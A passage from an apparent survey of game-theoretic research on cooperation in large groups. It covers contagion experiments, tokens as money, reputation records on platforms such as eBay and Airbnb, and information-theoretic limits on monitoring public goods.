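| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 80% |

A defection spreads faster in larger groups, so cooperation is easier to sustain when more of the population meets at once. Subjects responded to group size. When they met in pairs, they also responded to the size of the bonus, though with 12 subjects in each treatment that effect is only marginally significant. Subjects who thought their own actions had a negligible effect would have defected in every treatment.

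Duffy and Xie then put more humans into the population, keeping meetings of six and a bonus of 0.5. The cooperation rate was 80 per cent with one human, 42 per cent with two, and 6 and 10 per cent in the two sessions with six. The population was the same size throughout, defection could spread just as fast, and subjects read the same description of the robots. Duffy and Xie conclude that strategic uncertainty, rather than an inability to work out the payoffs, destroys cooperation.

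This is the strongest evidence for that explanation, but it does not completely rule out the other. The instructions told subjects how the robots would react to a defection. People without such a description might not realise that a defection can spread. The humans also stayed together from one game to the next, whereas the robots started every game afresh. Subjects who met defectors early could therefore have been reacting to experience rather than uncertainty.

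Doubts about other people also reduce Anna's real influence. Suppose each other human cooperates at the start with probability 80 per cent, and one defector is enough to make cooperation collapse. The chance that cooperation depends on Anna is then 80 per cent with one other human, 33 per cent with five and about 5 per cent with 13. In the largest group, she is nearly right to behave as though her choice had no effect. The two explanations disagree only about someone who trusts the others and still thinks her own defection would have no consequences. To find such people, an experimenter would have to ask subjects how they expect others to behave if they themselves defect and if they don't. Duffy and Ochs asked only what subjects expected the others to do in the next round.

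### Larger groups that stay together

Cooperation could also fall with group size because it is harder to sustain in equilibrium in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. Their groups had 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9 members, who stayed together for a whole game instead of being randomly rematched. Each player could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and a game lasted 60 seconds on average.

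In the basic version, everybody earned points at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6, whatever the size of the group. The gain from defecting and the loss if the others all stopped cooperating were therefore the same in groups of any size, so the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium was the same too.

Cooperation still declined as the groups grew. The decline was weaker with two other sets of payoffs, one with a larger gain from lone defection and one with a larger loss from lone cooperation. People cooperated less overall under both. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, since a cooperator in a larger group depends on more people.

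However, a defector also hurts each of the others less in a larger group. Payoffs depend on the share of the other members who cooperate, so one defector reduces a partner's earnings rate from 14 to 6 in a pair, but only from 14 to 13 in a group of nine. Anna might reasonably doubt that eight people would stop cooperating over a single point. The design cannot show whether she is worrying about the others' strategies or feeling that her own action hardly matters.

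### Tokens

Duffy and Puzzello (2013), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, tested whether strangers trade better with money than without it. They used a version of the Lagos–Wright model, in groups of 6 and 14 with a continuation probability of 5/6. In each random pair, a coin toss made one person the producer and the other the consumer. The consumer asked for q units of a good and could offer some of her tokens, which the experimenters never redeemed. The producer could accept or refuse. Production cost him q points and gave the consumer 7 ln(1 + q) points, so the efficient quantity was 6. After each round of pairs, subjects could trade a second good for tokens in a market.

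In theory, subjects did not need the tokens. Under the threat of contagion, producers could supply 6 units as gifts in equilibrium, compared with only 4 units in the equilibrium with money. In the groups of 14, gifts of 6 units required a δ of at least 0.826, just below the actual value of 0.833. Duffy and Puzzello compared these sessions with others that had no tokens.

| Group | Requests accepted | Average units per trade | Share of possible gains achieved |
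|---|---|---|---|
| 6, with tokens | 51% | 4.2 | 43% |
| 6, without tokens | 51% | 1.2 | 27% |
| 14, with tokens | 41% | 3.5 | 31% |
| 14, without tokens | 40% | 1.2 | 21% |

Subjects used tokens in more than 95 per cent of trades. Producers accepted requests about equally often with and without tokens, but consumers asked for and received about three times as much when they could pay. Trade was still far from efficient, mainly because producers refused about half of the requests.

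The sessions without tokens also tested the argument of Aliprantis and colleagues that a public market lets strangers manage without money. After each round of pairs, every subject could give up 1 point to produce one unit of a good that the whole group shared equally, and everyone saw the average. Subjects could have produced it to show that they were still cooperating, but they did so only 4 per cent of the time in groups of six and 2 per cent in groups of 14. Something like contagion did occur in the pairs, where producers who had already refused a request, or had one of their own refused, were less likely to accept the next. Duffy and Puzzello found no such effect in the sessions with tokens.

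Tokens seem to matter less in very small groups. Duffy and Puzzello report that Camera and Casari (2014) gave tokens to groups of four and found no increase in average cooperation. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) found that cooperation fell as groups grew when subjects had no tokens, but held steady when they had them.

Both explanations of the decline with size are consistent with this. Someone who feels negligible can still see the point of earning a token. Tokens also reduce the need for trust, because if one person refuses them, Anna loses one sale and trade need not collapse. In Duffy and Puzzello (2014), *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money in a Search Model*, however, the timing of the tokens mattered. Groups that had them from the start traded more, and trade fell sharply when the experimenters took them away halfway through. Groups that first received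 tokens halfway through used them but gained nothing. If feeling negligible were the whole problem, tokens should have helped these groups too. They had already settled on trading very little, and they seem to have kept expecting this of one another.

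## Markets where each person carries a record

A seller on eBay deals with strangers who can look up how she has treated other people. Economists model such markets as a continuum of people who are randomly paired each round and see part of their partner's past before they act. Informational independence still holds for the population as a whole, because nothing Anna does changes the mix of records among the people she will meet. It fails only for her own record, which her future partners see and which includes what she does today. Her expected future payoff therefore depends on her current action, and she may have a reason to cooperate even though she has zero weight in the population.

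### Why theorists choose a continuum here

A continuum rules out contagion, as Pei (2024) notes in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, so any cooperation in the model must come from the records.

A continuum also makes the model much easier to solve. In a finite population, if Anna meets three cheats in a row, she may conclude that cooperation is collapsing, and a theorist has to keep track of that belief and of what others believe about it. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) assumes a continuum in which the share of people with each record is constant. Anna can then treat three cheats in a row as bad luck, and she needs to consider only her own record and her partner's.

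### Cheats and punishers look alike

In *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, Takahashi (2010) assumes that people see everything their partner has done, but not what others did to him. The obvious strategy is to cooperate if neither partner has ever defected, and to defect otherwise. If Anna's partner has never defected, she cooperates when δ ≥ g/(1 + g), as in the two-player game.

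The difficulty comes when she meets Bob, who once cheated. He is going to defect. If she defects too, she gets nothing today, and nothing later either, because her own record now has a defection in it. If she cooperates, she loses l today but keeps her spotless record, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). She therefore punishes him only if

δ ≤ l/(1 + l).

More patient people would spare Bob to protect their own records, and the threat that keeps everyone honest would disappear.

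With g = 1 and l = 3, the strategy works for δ between 0.5 and 0.75. People with a higher δ can split the rounds into separate games, as Ellison suggested for contagion. At δ = 0.99, fifty separate games bring the effective discount factor down to about 0.61. According to Celiktemur's (2011) seminar slides, *Micro Theory Reading Group*, some number of games always works if g < l and δ exceeds g(1 + l)/((1 + g)l), which is two thirds in this example. If g ≥ l, no discount factor satisfies both conditions, so splitting the rounds does not help. Universal defection is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning one where everybody strictly prefers the action they are supposed to take.

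### Keeping everyone indifferent

Takahashi's other solution works for any g and l. Each person's record translates into a number V between 0 and 1, and her partner cooperates with probability V, whatever his own record looks like. After each round her number changes to

(V − (1 − δ)u)/δ,

where u is the payoff she could expect from the action she took. The rule lowers V by just enough to cancel any gain from defecting.

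Take g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9, and let Anna start with V = 1. If she cooperates, V stays at 1. If she defects, she gains 1 today and V falls to 0.89. Her average payoff is then 0.11 lower in every later round, a total loss of exactly 1. She is therefore indifferent between the two actions and willing to cooperate or defect depending on her partner's record. Defecting to punish a partner lowers her record as much as defecting to cheat one, but the extra payoff from defecting compensates her for it. The method requires δ to be at least g/(1 + g) and at least l/(1 + l).

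Indifference also makes these equilibria fragile. Anna does equally well whatever she does, so she has no reason to look at her partner's record. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, notes that Takahashi's result fails if looking costs even an infinitesimal amount, and restores cooperation by letting partners talk to each other. Pei worries that such equilibria may not survive if people have private information about their own payoffs. Someone who enjoys cooperating slightly more than the model assumes is no longer indifferent and will ignore the record.

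A mistake by many people at once can cause trouble too. Let m be the average V in the population, which is also the share of people who cooperate. Averaging Takahashi's rule over everybody gives

change in m per round = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (l − g) × m(1 − m).

If everyone has V = 1, nothing changes. If a group of positive size defects by mistake, m falls below 1. Cooperation then recovers if g < l, stays at the lower level if g = l, and dies out if g > l. With g = 1, l = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a fall from 100 to 99 per cent brings cooperation below half after about 85 rounds.

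### A few people who ignore their incentives

In an experiment, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021, *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*) found that information about partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself, and they estimated that some subjects always defect. Heller and Mohlin's model includes people like this. A small share ε of its continuum are commitment types, who follow fixed strategies, while everyone else is rational and does not discount the future. Before acting, each person sees k of her partner's past actions, drawn at random from his whole history. Heller and Mohlin look for behaviour that remains an equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero.

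Even a tiny ε breaks Takahashi's construction, because records now help predict what a partner will do. If Bob's record shows a defection, he is more likely to be a commitment type who will defect again. Defecting gains Anna l if her partner defects and g if he cooperates, so unless g = l she cannot be indifferent between cooperating and defecting both against Bob and against someone with a clean record.

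When g exceeds l, defection is most tempting against people with good records, because they are likely to cooperate. Rational players therefore save their defections for them. Someone who always defects then meets at least as much cooperation as anyone else and also gains from defecting, so universal defection is the only equilibrium, however many actions people see. This result assumes that people respond only to the sample, and not to the date or their own past. If they can use those as well, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible.

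When g is less than l and people see at least two actions, full cooperation is possible in the limit. Rational people cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more, and a fraction q of them defect after seeing exactly one. If q were 0, Anna could defect now and then with little risk of retaliation, because hardly anyone would see two of her defections at once. If q were 1, each defection would lead about k people to defect in response, and defection would spread.

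Heller and Mohlin work out q for g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, with commitment types who toss a coin in every round. One third of the people who show a single defection turn out to be commitment types, and half of those will defect now, so Anna's partner defects with probability 1/6. Her gain from defecting is

3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3.

On average, two future partners will see this defection. A fraction q of them will respond by defecting, and each who does lowers her payoff by 1 + l = 4, so her expected loss is 8q. Setting this equal to 4/3 gives q = 1/6. When 1 per cent of players are commitment types, rational players defect in only about 0.5 per cent of rounds.

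### Seeing only one action

If people see only one past action, cooperation also requires g to be less than 1. Someone who always defects will always show a defection, and a fraction 1 − q of rational players will cooperate with her anyway. She earns (1 + g)(1 − q), while cooperators earn about 1. Deterring her therefore requires

q ≥ g/(1 + g).

With two observations this problem does not arise, because she always shows two defections and nobody rational cooperates with her.

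The value of q again has to make a rational player indifferent after seeing a defection. Let P be the probability that a partner who shows a defection will defect now. Since one future partner on average will see what she does, indifference means that

q(1 + l) = g + P(l − g).

Substituting this into the condition on q gives P ≥ g/(1 + g). But rational players respond to a fraction q of the defections they see, so a fraction q of all visible defections come from rational players, who will almost certainly cooperate with Anna. Only the remaining 1 − q come from commitment types, so P is at most 1 − q. Since q must be at least g/(1 + g), P is at most 1/(1 + g). Both conditions on P can hold only if g ≤ 1. The case g = 1 is also ruled out, because it would require every commitment type to always defect, and the model always includes some who sometimes cooperate.

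The game with g = 1 and l = 3 therefore fails with one observation. If the commitment types toss coins, q would have to be 0.4, and someone who always defected would earn 1.2.

### Steady states of records

In Heller and Mohlin's model people have been playing forever, whereas in Clark and colleagues' model each person survives to the next round with probability γ, and newcomers with blank records replace those who leave. People do not otherwise discount the future, so γ serves as the discount factor δ. A strategy determines how the share of people with each record changes from round to round. In a steady state, these shares stay constant.

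Clark and colleagues prove that a steady state exists for any strategy if each person's record depends only on her own actions, or only on her own and her partners' actions. With more complicated records, a steady state may not exist. In their example, when two people are matched, both of their records become one more than the higher of the two. If γ exceeds one half, the records keep rising and the share of people with each record never settles.

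A strategy may also have several steady states. If everybody sees three past actions and copies the majority, then universal cooperation, universal defection and an even split all reproduce themselves. Heller and Mohlin (2015) show in *Unique Stationary Behavior* that the strategies in a population always have a single steady state if people see fewer than one past action on average, but may have several if they see more. A continuum removes random variation from aggregate behaviour, but the steady state a population reaches may still depend on its history.

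Errors in the records matter a great deal here. Return to the strategy of cooperating only if both records are spotless, and suppose that a fraction e of cooperative acts go down as defections. A person keeps a spotless record only if she survives, meets someone else with a spotless record, and suffers no error. The share μ of people with spotless records therefore satisfies

μ = 1 − γ + γ(1 − e)μ².

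With no errors and γ = 0.99, this equation has two solutions, μ = 100 per cent and μ = 1 per cent. If one act in a thousand is recorded wrongly, only the solution near 1 per cent remains, because each stained record stains the next partner's record until only newcomers have spotless ones.

Separate games solve this too. With 91 of them, a person survives from one round of a given game to the next with probability about 0.4 (the effective γ), and μ in that game is 99.8 per cent. Stained people leave faster than they stain others, which requires an effective γ below one half because each stained record turns into two every round if both partners survive. The effective γ must also exceed g/(1 + g) to deter cheating, and both requirements can be met only if g < 1.

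Clark and colleagues find that cooperation is still possible with g ≥ 1 if l > g + g². Their strategy includes "supercooperators", who cooperate even with partners who are about to defect. A supercooperator is one recorded defection away from permanent bad standing, so she accepts the loss l to avoid it. Because she does not punish, she stays in good standing longer, which leaves fewer people in bad standing for the others to punish.

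If neither condition holds, or if g ≥ l, nobody cooperates in any strict equilibrium in which partners never settle for an outcome when they could sustain another that both prefer. When g ≥ l, any record that makes it worth Anna giving up g to cooperate with a cooperator also makes it worth giving up l to cooperate with a defector. She and everyone else therefore treat all partners alike, so nobody gains from a good record.

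Better records remove the difficulty. Suppose a record also shows what each past partner did, and people count a defection as bad only if the partner cooperated. Both partners see both records, so a cheat who is about to be punished knows it and defects too. The punisher's record then shows a mutual defection, which doesn't count against her. Clark and colleagues show that this supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. Airbnb users can look up this kind of information, in the feedback that a partner left about others, but eBay users cannot. Letting people refuse to trade can also be enough. Nobody is tempted to walk away from an honest partner, so the record need not count it against someone who walks away from a cheat.

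In Heller and Mohlin's model, people do not know what sample their partner has seen, so a punisher often defects against someone who is cooperating. If people see what both sides did in past matches, cooperation requires g < (l + 1)/2. They do better with less information, because cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if the record omits what a person did to partners who defected.

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) study how much noise this kind of cooperation can withstand. A joint project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise, and people see each other's past successes and failures. With g = 0.2, the highest average payoff the community can sustain is 0.94 if p = 0.9 and 0.58 if p = 0.6. Below p = 0.56, there is no cooperation. Fixed pairs lose less from noise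 because their punishments do not spread to innocent people.

### People who edit their own records

Businesses sometimes pay customers to remove bad reviews. In the published version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) lets people erase entries from their own records, or add them, before each match. He concludes that people who live long enough almost never cooperate, however little they discount the future.

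If people can erase entries from their records, Anna can always defect today, delete the evidence, and enter tomorrow with the record she has now. Her prospects therefore never get worse, and she will cooperate only if doing so improves them enough to make up for what she gives up by not defecting. But they cannot improve forever, since she can earn at most 1 + g per round. If g = l = 1 and she discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round, not counting the chance that she leaves the market, she can have a reason to cooperate in at most about 18 rounds of her life. If she expects to live for 1,000 rounds, that is less than 2 per cent of them.

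If people can add entries instead, Anna's prospects can never improve, because she could have given herself tomorrow's record today. She then cooperates only for fear of a worse record. But if records contain errors, cooperating sometimes worsens her record too, and her prospects decline until they can fall no further and she has no reason to cooperate. Without errors this decline need not happen, and everyone can cooperate if people refuse to help anyone whose record shows a defection.

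Very short-lived people do not cooperate either, because they have too little time to benefit from a good record. Some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans. Pei's 2024 version describes an equilibrium for the case of erasing with g > l. Juniors, who have never cooperated, always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Seniors, who have cooperated at least once, defect against everybody. Juniors cooperate to become seniors because seniors receive help from juniors. If people expect to live for 100 rounds, about 99 per cent are seniors, and a senior meets a junior only about once in 100 rounds. The benefit of becoming a senior is then too small to make cooperating worthwhile.

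This equilibrium needs g > l, the opposite of the condition in Heller and Mohlin's model. When people can erase entries, those with the best prospects always defect, since they have nothing more to gain. Rewarding them requires others to cooperate with known defectors. If g ≤ l, anyone willing to do that would also cooperate with everybody else, so those with the best prospects would be treated no better than those with the worst. When people can only add entries, the condition reverses, and some cooperation is possible if g < l.

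### What a large finite population changes

Takahashi proves that his result for indifferent players also holds in finite populations. In his equilibrium, people respond only to their partner's record and ignore their own, so Anna's prospects depend on her record alone. It makes no difference whether she meets Bob again or meets someone he has met. The same strategies are an equilibrium in a population of any size, and the δ they require does not rise with N, whereas contagion requires people to be more patient as the population grows.

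Heller and Mohlin assert, without proving it, that their results carry over to a large finite population. They say that a formal treatment would add much complexity and little insight, and that contagion, the known difference between finite and infinite populations, fails anyway if one person always defects. The claim is plausible for their cooperative equilibrium. In the example with q = 1/6, two people on average see each defection and one in six of them responds by defecting, so each defection causes an average of one third of a further defection. The chain dies out after reaching a few people, and in a population of a million it would almost never come back to Anna.

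Their claim that nobody cooperates when g > l is harder to transfer to a finite population. Their players do not discount the future, and a finite population of fully patient people may have many other equilibria. The assumption that people respond only to the sample rules out contagion by itself, whatever the size of the population. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that a few always-defectors can prevent cooperation among strangers at any level of patience, but they assumed that nobody can treat one person worse than another. Records make such treatment possible, so their theorem does not settle whether the claim transfers.

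Clark and colleagues prove their theorems for a continuum, and errors in the records matter when applying them to real populations. If there are no errors, γ = 0.99 and people cooperate only when both records are spotless, universal cooperation is a steady state of the continuum. One accidental defection changes nothing there, because the people whose records it stains make up a zero share of the population. In a population of a million, the number of stained records at first nearly doubles every round, and after about 25 rounds only 1 per cent of people have spotless records. With a small error rate, a positive share of records is stained in the continuum as well, so universal cooperation is no longer a steady state there either. The version with 91 separate games survives in both cases, because an accidental defection spreads to only about two other people on average before it dies out.

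One step of Pei's argument fails in a finite population. Anna can erase a defection from her record but not from Bob's memory. If he responds by defecting against others, the consequences may reach her whatever her record shows, and a small group of patient people might cooperate for that reason. Pei cites Levine and Pesendorfer for conditions under which large populations behave like a continuum. His theorems concern only the continuum, so they do not establish whether those conditions hold when people can edit their own records.

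## A public good and a published total

Many groups observe only what their members have done together, such as the level of a shared reservoir, the profit of a partnership or the price of a crop, and have no record of what each person did. David Hume argued that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they share, because each would see that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could not agree to do so. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote him at the start of *Repeated Games with Many Players*, where they work out how much a large group has to know about its members before they will cooperate.

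In the public good example, each of N people chooses in every round whether to contribute. Everyone receives an amount equal to the fraction of the group that contributed, and contributors pay a cost c. If c = 0.5, each person gets 0.5 a round when everybody contributes and 0 when nobody does. Anna's contribution costs her 0.5 and adds only 1/N to what she receives, so in a group of more than two she does better in any single round by keeping her money.

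### One light for the whole group

Suppose people see only the public light from the first section, which turns red if anyone fails to contribute. Once it turns red, everyone stops contributing for good. Without mistakes, Anna gets 0.5 in every round by contributing, or almost 1 today and nothing afterwards by holding back. If δ is at least 0.5, one bit of information per round is enough to keep a group of any size contributing.

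Independent mistakes, which economists call trembles, undo this in large groups. If each person does the opposite of what she intends 1 per cent of the time, Anna is still pivotal in about 37 per cent of rounds in a group of 100, but almost never in a group of 1,000.

A lower threshold for the light makes Anna pivotal more often. If it turns red only when fewer than 990 of 1,000 people contribute, she is pivotal when exactly 989 of the others do, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. With a million people, even the best threshold makes her pivotal only 0.4 per cent of the time.

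The source of the errors matters. Suppose nobody trembles but the bulb is faulty and shows the wrong colour 1 per cent of the time. Anna's choice then changes the colour in every round in which the others contribute, and a δ of 0.51 is enough for a group of any size. Noise in a public signal therefore hides Anna's choice only if it hides the difference between one missing contribution and none. Independent trembles hide that difference in every possible signal, because other people's mistakes are always mixed up with her choice. Without them, a theorist has to assume that the signal changes smoothly, so that its probabilities hardly move when a tiny share of the group acts differently.

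### Large markets with a noisy price

Economists first worked this out for firms. Cournot had proposed in the nineteenth century that markets with many firms are competitive, but firms that meet repeatedly might keep prices high for fear of one another's reactions. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, first published in 1980, Green (1982) reconciled the two ideas by showing that firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain such collusion unless information is extremely precise.

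Green enlarged his market by adding copies of the original, which keeps the ratio of firms to consumers and the competitive price the same. He then compared these markets with one whose firms form a probability space, as in a continuum. He held δ fixed, assumed that the signal changes smoothly, and considered only trigger strategies, in which firms collude until the signal looks bad and then punish.

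A large number of firms does not by itself prevent collusion. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) studies a repeated market in which firms choose quantities and the number of firms grows without limit. The folk theorem still holds there if and only if demand grows as fast as the number of firms and the price without collusion stays below the highest possible marginal cost.

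In 1990 Hamid Sabourian extended Green's result to games in which each player's payoff depends on her own action and an anonymous aggregate, which reflects how many people take each action but not who they are. When the population is large, long-lived players behave myopically in every equilibrium of these games. *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1998) drops the anonymity requirement, so the aggregate may give some people's actions more weight than others' and players may respond to signals about particular people. Its proof is also simpler because it uses a limit on how many players can be pivotal at once.

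### How much influence there is to share

Take any rule that turns the light red or green on the basis of what people do, and let π be the probability that someone who means to contribute fails to. Define person i's influence, V_i, as the probability of red if she did not contribute minus the probability of red if she did. The light's variance is at most 1/4, as for any yes-or-no event. Knowing whether person i contributed explains π(1 − π)V_i² of that variance. Because the trembles are independent, no two people explain the same part of it, so the total explained cannot exceed the total there is:

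π(1 − π) × (V_1² + V_2² + … + V_N²) ≤ 1/4.

It follows that the average influence is at most 1/(2√(π(1 − π)N)), whatever the rule. With 1 per cent trembles the limits are these:

| Group size | Anna's chance of being pivotal, strict light | Same chance, best threshold | Most that average influence can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 13% | 16% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

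The inequality also limits how many people can have at least a given influence. With 1 per cent trembles, at most about 2,500 people can have an influence of 10 per cent or more, however large the group is.

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (1996) gives the sharpest version, proving that influence is greatest when everyone's signal has the same distribution and a simple majority decides the outcome. The argument from variance gives a slightly weaker bound but requires less independence. Becker's *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* (2011) uses it to show that a bound of the same order holds if each pair of people's signals is independent, even if larger sets of signals are not.

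Anna's limited influence on the light also limits her incentive to contribute. Whatever the light shows, her payoff from later rounds will be between 0 and about 1/(1 − δ). Not contributing saves her 0.5 today, so she contributes only if her influence multiplied by δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9 this requires an influence of 5.6 per cent. With 1 per cent trembles, the average person can have that much influence only in groups of up to about 8,200, so no one-bit signal can get a larger group to contribute in full. The limit rises with patience, to about a million at δ = 0.99.

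A small minority may still have reason to contribute in an enormous group. If the light depended only on what Anna did, she would have all the influence. Monitoring one person is useful when only that person is tempted to deviate. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who chooses the quality of a product that N − 1 buyers can buy or refuse. The buyers do not want to deviate if quality is high. If they see the quality in each round and trembles occur with a probability of 10 per cent, a δ of 0.59 is enough for the seller to mostly provide high quality, however many buyers there are. The general theorems therefore concern the average player and allow a few exceptions.

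### A signal that protects privacy

In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) borrow a measure of how well a signal hides individuals from computer scientists who study how to publish statistics from a database without exposing anyone in it. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, when one person changes her action, the probability P of any event about the signal becomes at most e^ε × P + γ. When ε and γ are small, nobody who sees the signal can learn much about what Anna did.

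Such a signal also gives the others little basis for punishing her. Rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The expected value of Anna's future, as a per-round average, then changes by at most ε + γ when she changes her action. Since the future counts δ/(1 − δ) times as much as today, she will never pass up a gain today of more than

(δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ).

In a continuum with informational independence, the value of Anna's future was a constant, K, so she played myopically. Here her actions can change K a little, so she plays almost myopically. The sum ε + γ measures how far the group is from the continuum.

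Suppose a statistics office publishes the share of people who contributed, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Anna's contribution moves the true share by 1/N, so it changes the probability of any published result by at most about 40/N. This bound is γ, and ε can be zero. The table gives the most she would give up in one round, as a percentage of the range of payoffs.

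| Group size | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | no limit | no limit |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 40% | no limit |
| 1 million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

This example does not require anyone to tremble. The error is common to everyone, as with the faulty bulb, but here it is an error in measuring a share that Anna barely changes.

Privacy holds under any later analysis of the signal, so a statistician could not recover Anna's action from the published figure. It also holds when people see several signals, such as a noisy price and a noisy share, with ε growing roughly as the square root of the number of signals while the γs add up. Pai and colleagues apply the theorem to an industry whose firms see only a market price that moves up and down with random changes in demand. They conclude that a large enough industry may be unable to collude.

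People may also get different signals. Suppose each person privately learns, with some error, what each of her actions would have earned. In equilibrium, each person's action is nearly the best for that round given what she has seen, though correlated signals may make people's actions correlated too. For this to follow in a large group of N people, one person's effect on another's payoff must be much smaller than 1/√N. Strangers who play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs do not meet that condition, because Anna's action has a large effect on her partner's payoff, and any signal that tells him his payoff also gives him information about what she did.

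The loss of incentives can sometimes help people. Repeated games also have equilibria in which people do worse than in a single round, because each fears punishment for doing anything else. These equilibria disappear when the signal protects privacy.

### Information per person

These results fix δ and let N grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky let N, δ and the quality of the signal vary together. In their model, Anna's action leads to an individual outcome, which is partly random and independent of everyone else's. The public signal depends only on these outcomes. It may be a colour, a price, or a list of everything everybody did.

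The theorem uses the signal's channel capacity, C, a concept from information theory. If X is the list of individual outcomes and Y is the signal, the mutual information between them is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. C is the largest mutual information that any behaviour by the players could produce. It is at most the logarithm of the number of possible signals, so a light with two colours has a capacity of at most one bit, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms that the theorem uses.

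Their impossibility theorem limits the average gain from deviating. This is what a typical player could add to her payoff by switching to her best one-round action, averaged over all rounds with later ones discounted. If every individual outcome has a probability of at least π and payoffs have a range of ū, the average gain in any equilibrium is at most

√( (δ/(1 − δ)) × (C/N) ) × (√2(1 − 2π)/π) × ū.

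When (1 − δ)N/C is large, this is close to zero and almost everybody plays almost myopically.

The proof starts from the fact that Anna affects the signal only through her own outcome. If her action changed the signal a lot, the signal would have to contain a lot of information about that outcome. Since the outcomes are independent, the signal's information about each person adds up to at most C, so the average per person is at most C/N. The sum can be less than C. For example, if two people's outcomes are each equally likely to be good or bad, a signal that shows only whether they match contains one bit about the pair and none about either person alone.

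The argument also uses a bound on how strong incentives can be when the signal is noisy. At δ = 0.99 the next 100 rounds or so matter to Anna, so she could in principle lose about 100 rounds of cooperation after one bad signal. But cooperation would never last if every bad signal did that. The group can instead review the record every 100 rounds. Chance makes the number of bad signals in a review vary by about √100 = 10, so any one signal changes the result about one time in ten. The incentive is therefore worth about 10 rounds of cooperation instead of 100. The older arguments did not give this bound because they bounded incentives one round at a time.

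The improvement matters a great deal in large groups. For the public good with a light of two colours and trembles of 10 per cent, the table gives the smallest value of δ/(1 − δ) at which each argument does not rule out everyone contributing in every round. This value is roughly the number of rounds that people must care about.

| Group size | Older argument | Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem |
|---|---|---|
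| 1 million | 300 | 1,250 |
| 100 million | 3,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 billion | 30,000 | 12.5 million |

With a signal of fixed capacity, patience must grow in proportion to the population rather than to its square root. Equivalently, for a fixed δ, the number of bits per round must be proportional to N. The constants are loose, especially when trembles are rare. With 1 per cent trembles, the new theorem improves on the older argument only in groups of more than about 140 million. The theorem applies to the game as a whole and does not improve on the older limits for play in any single round.

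A price or a total has a fixed capacity, even though it can take any value. A published share with an error of one percentage point carries less than five bits about who contributed, whether it describes a thousand people or a billion. The capacity of a rating system grows with the population because each person has their own rating, so the theorem allows cooperation there whenever people are patient. Capacity also grows with the population when strangers are matched at random, but the difficulty there is that the information is scattered across pairs.

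The theorem holds no matter who sees the signal, even if only a mediator sees it and privately recommends an action to each person. But it matters that the trembles are independent. If a shock hits K people at once, KC replaces C in the bound. If one shock hits everybody, N cancels out and a group of any size may be able to cooperate, as with the faulty bulb.

### Random audits

A group can supply the information by checking only some of its members. Suppose that in every round, the group checks each person with independent probability q, and everyone then learns who each checked person is and what she did. With two possible outcomes, the capacity of this signal is at most 0.69qN.

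Anna saves 0.5 by not contributing, so at q = 1 per cent she must lose at least 50 when a defection is exposed. The group can impose this loss on her alone, even though everyone enjoys the public good. The others contribute a little less often while she keeps contributing, so she bears more of the cost than they do. If she loses 0.1 a round and δ = 0.999, the punishment must last about 700 rounds, whatever the size of the group.

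In Sugaya and Wolitzky's construction, the patience required grows with the logarithm of the group size, N. Play is divided into long blocks, and audits during one block determine each person's treatment in the next. Occasionally someone's run of audits is so unusual that no treatment in the next block could be good or bad enough to match it. She then has no reason to cooperate for the rest of the block, and the whole group has to change what it does. If this has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to any given person in a block, a group of 100 can ignore it, but a group of ten million should expect ten cases per block. Cutting the chance to one in a billion takes blocks about one and a half times as long, and longer blocks require more patience.

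Their folk theorem says that if (1 − δ)N log N/C is close to zero under random audits, the group can sustain almost any outcome that is better for everyone than the equilibria of a single round. Cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, so the conditions in the two theorems differ only by a factor of log N, which is about 14 for a million people and 23 for eight billion. To cooperate, a million people with δ = 0.99 need facts about very roughly 10,000 individuals in every round, and audits might need to cover up to 14 times as many.

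The folk theorem assumes a separate signal about each person, so that nobody's actions affect the results of another person's audits. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether it holds without this assumption. The theorem also requires the gain from defecting to stay bounded as the group grows. It fails for firms that compete on price if the market grows with the number of firms, because one of N firms can then win N times its usual share by slightly undercutting the others.

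### Punishing everybody

Hume's neighbours feared that the whole project would collapse. Economists often model cartels the same way, with a price war that punishes every firm. Sugaya and Wolitzky study equilibria in which everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, or the group splits into two camps whose payoffs move in opposite directions. They prove that such equilibria support almost no cooperation unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in N.

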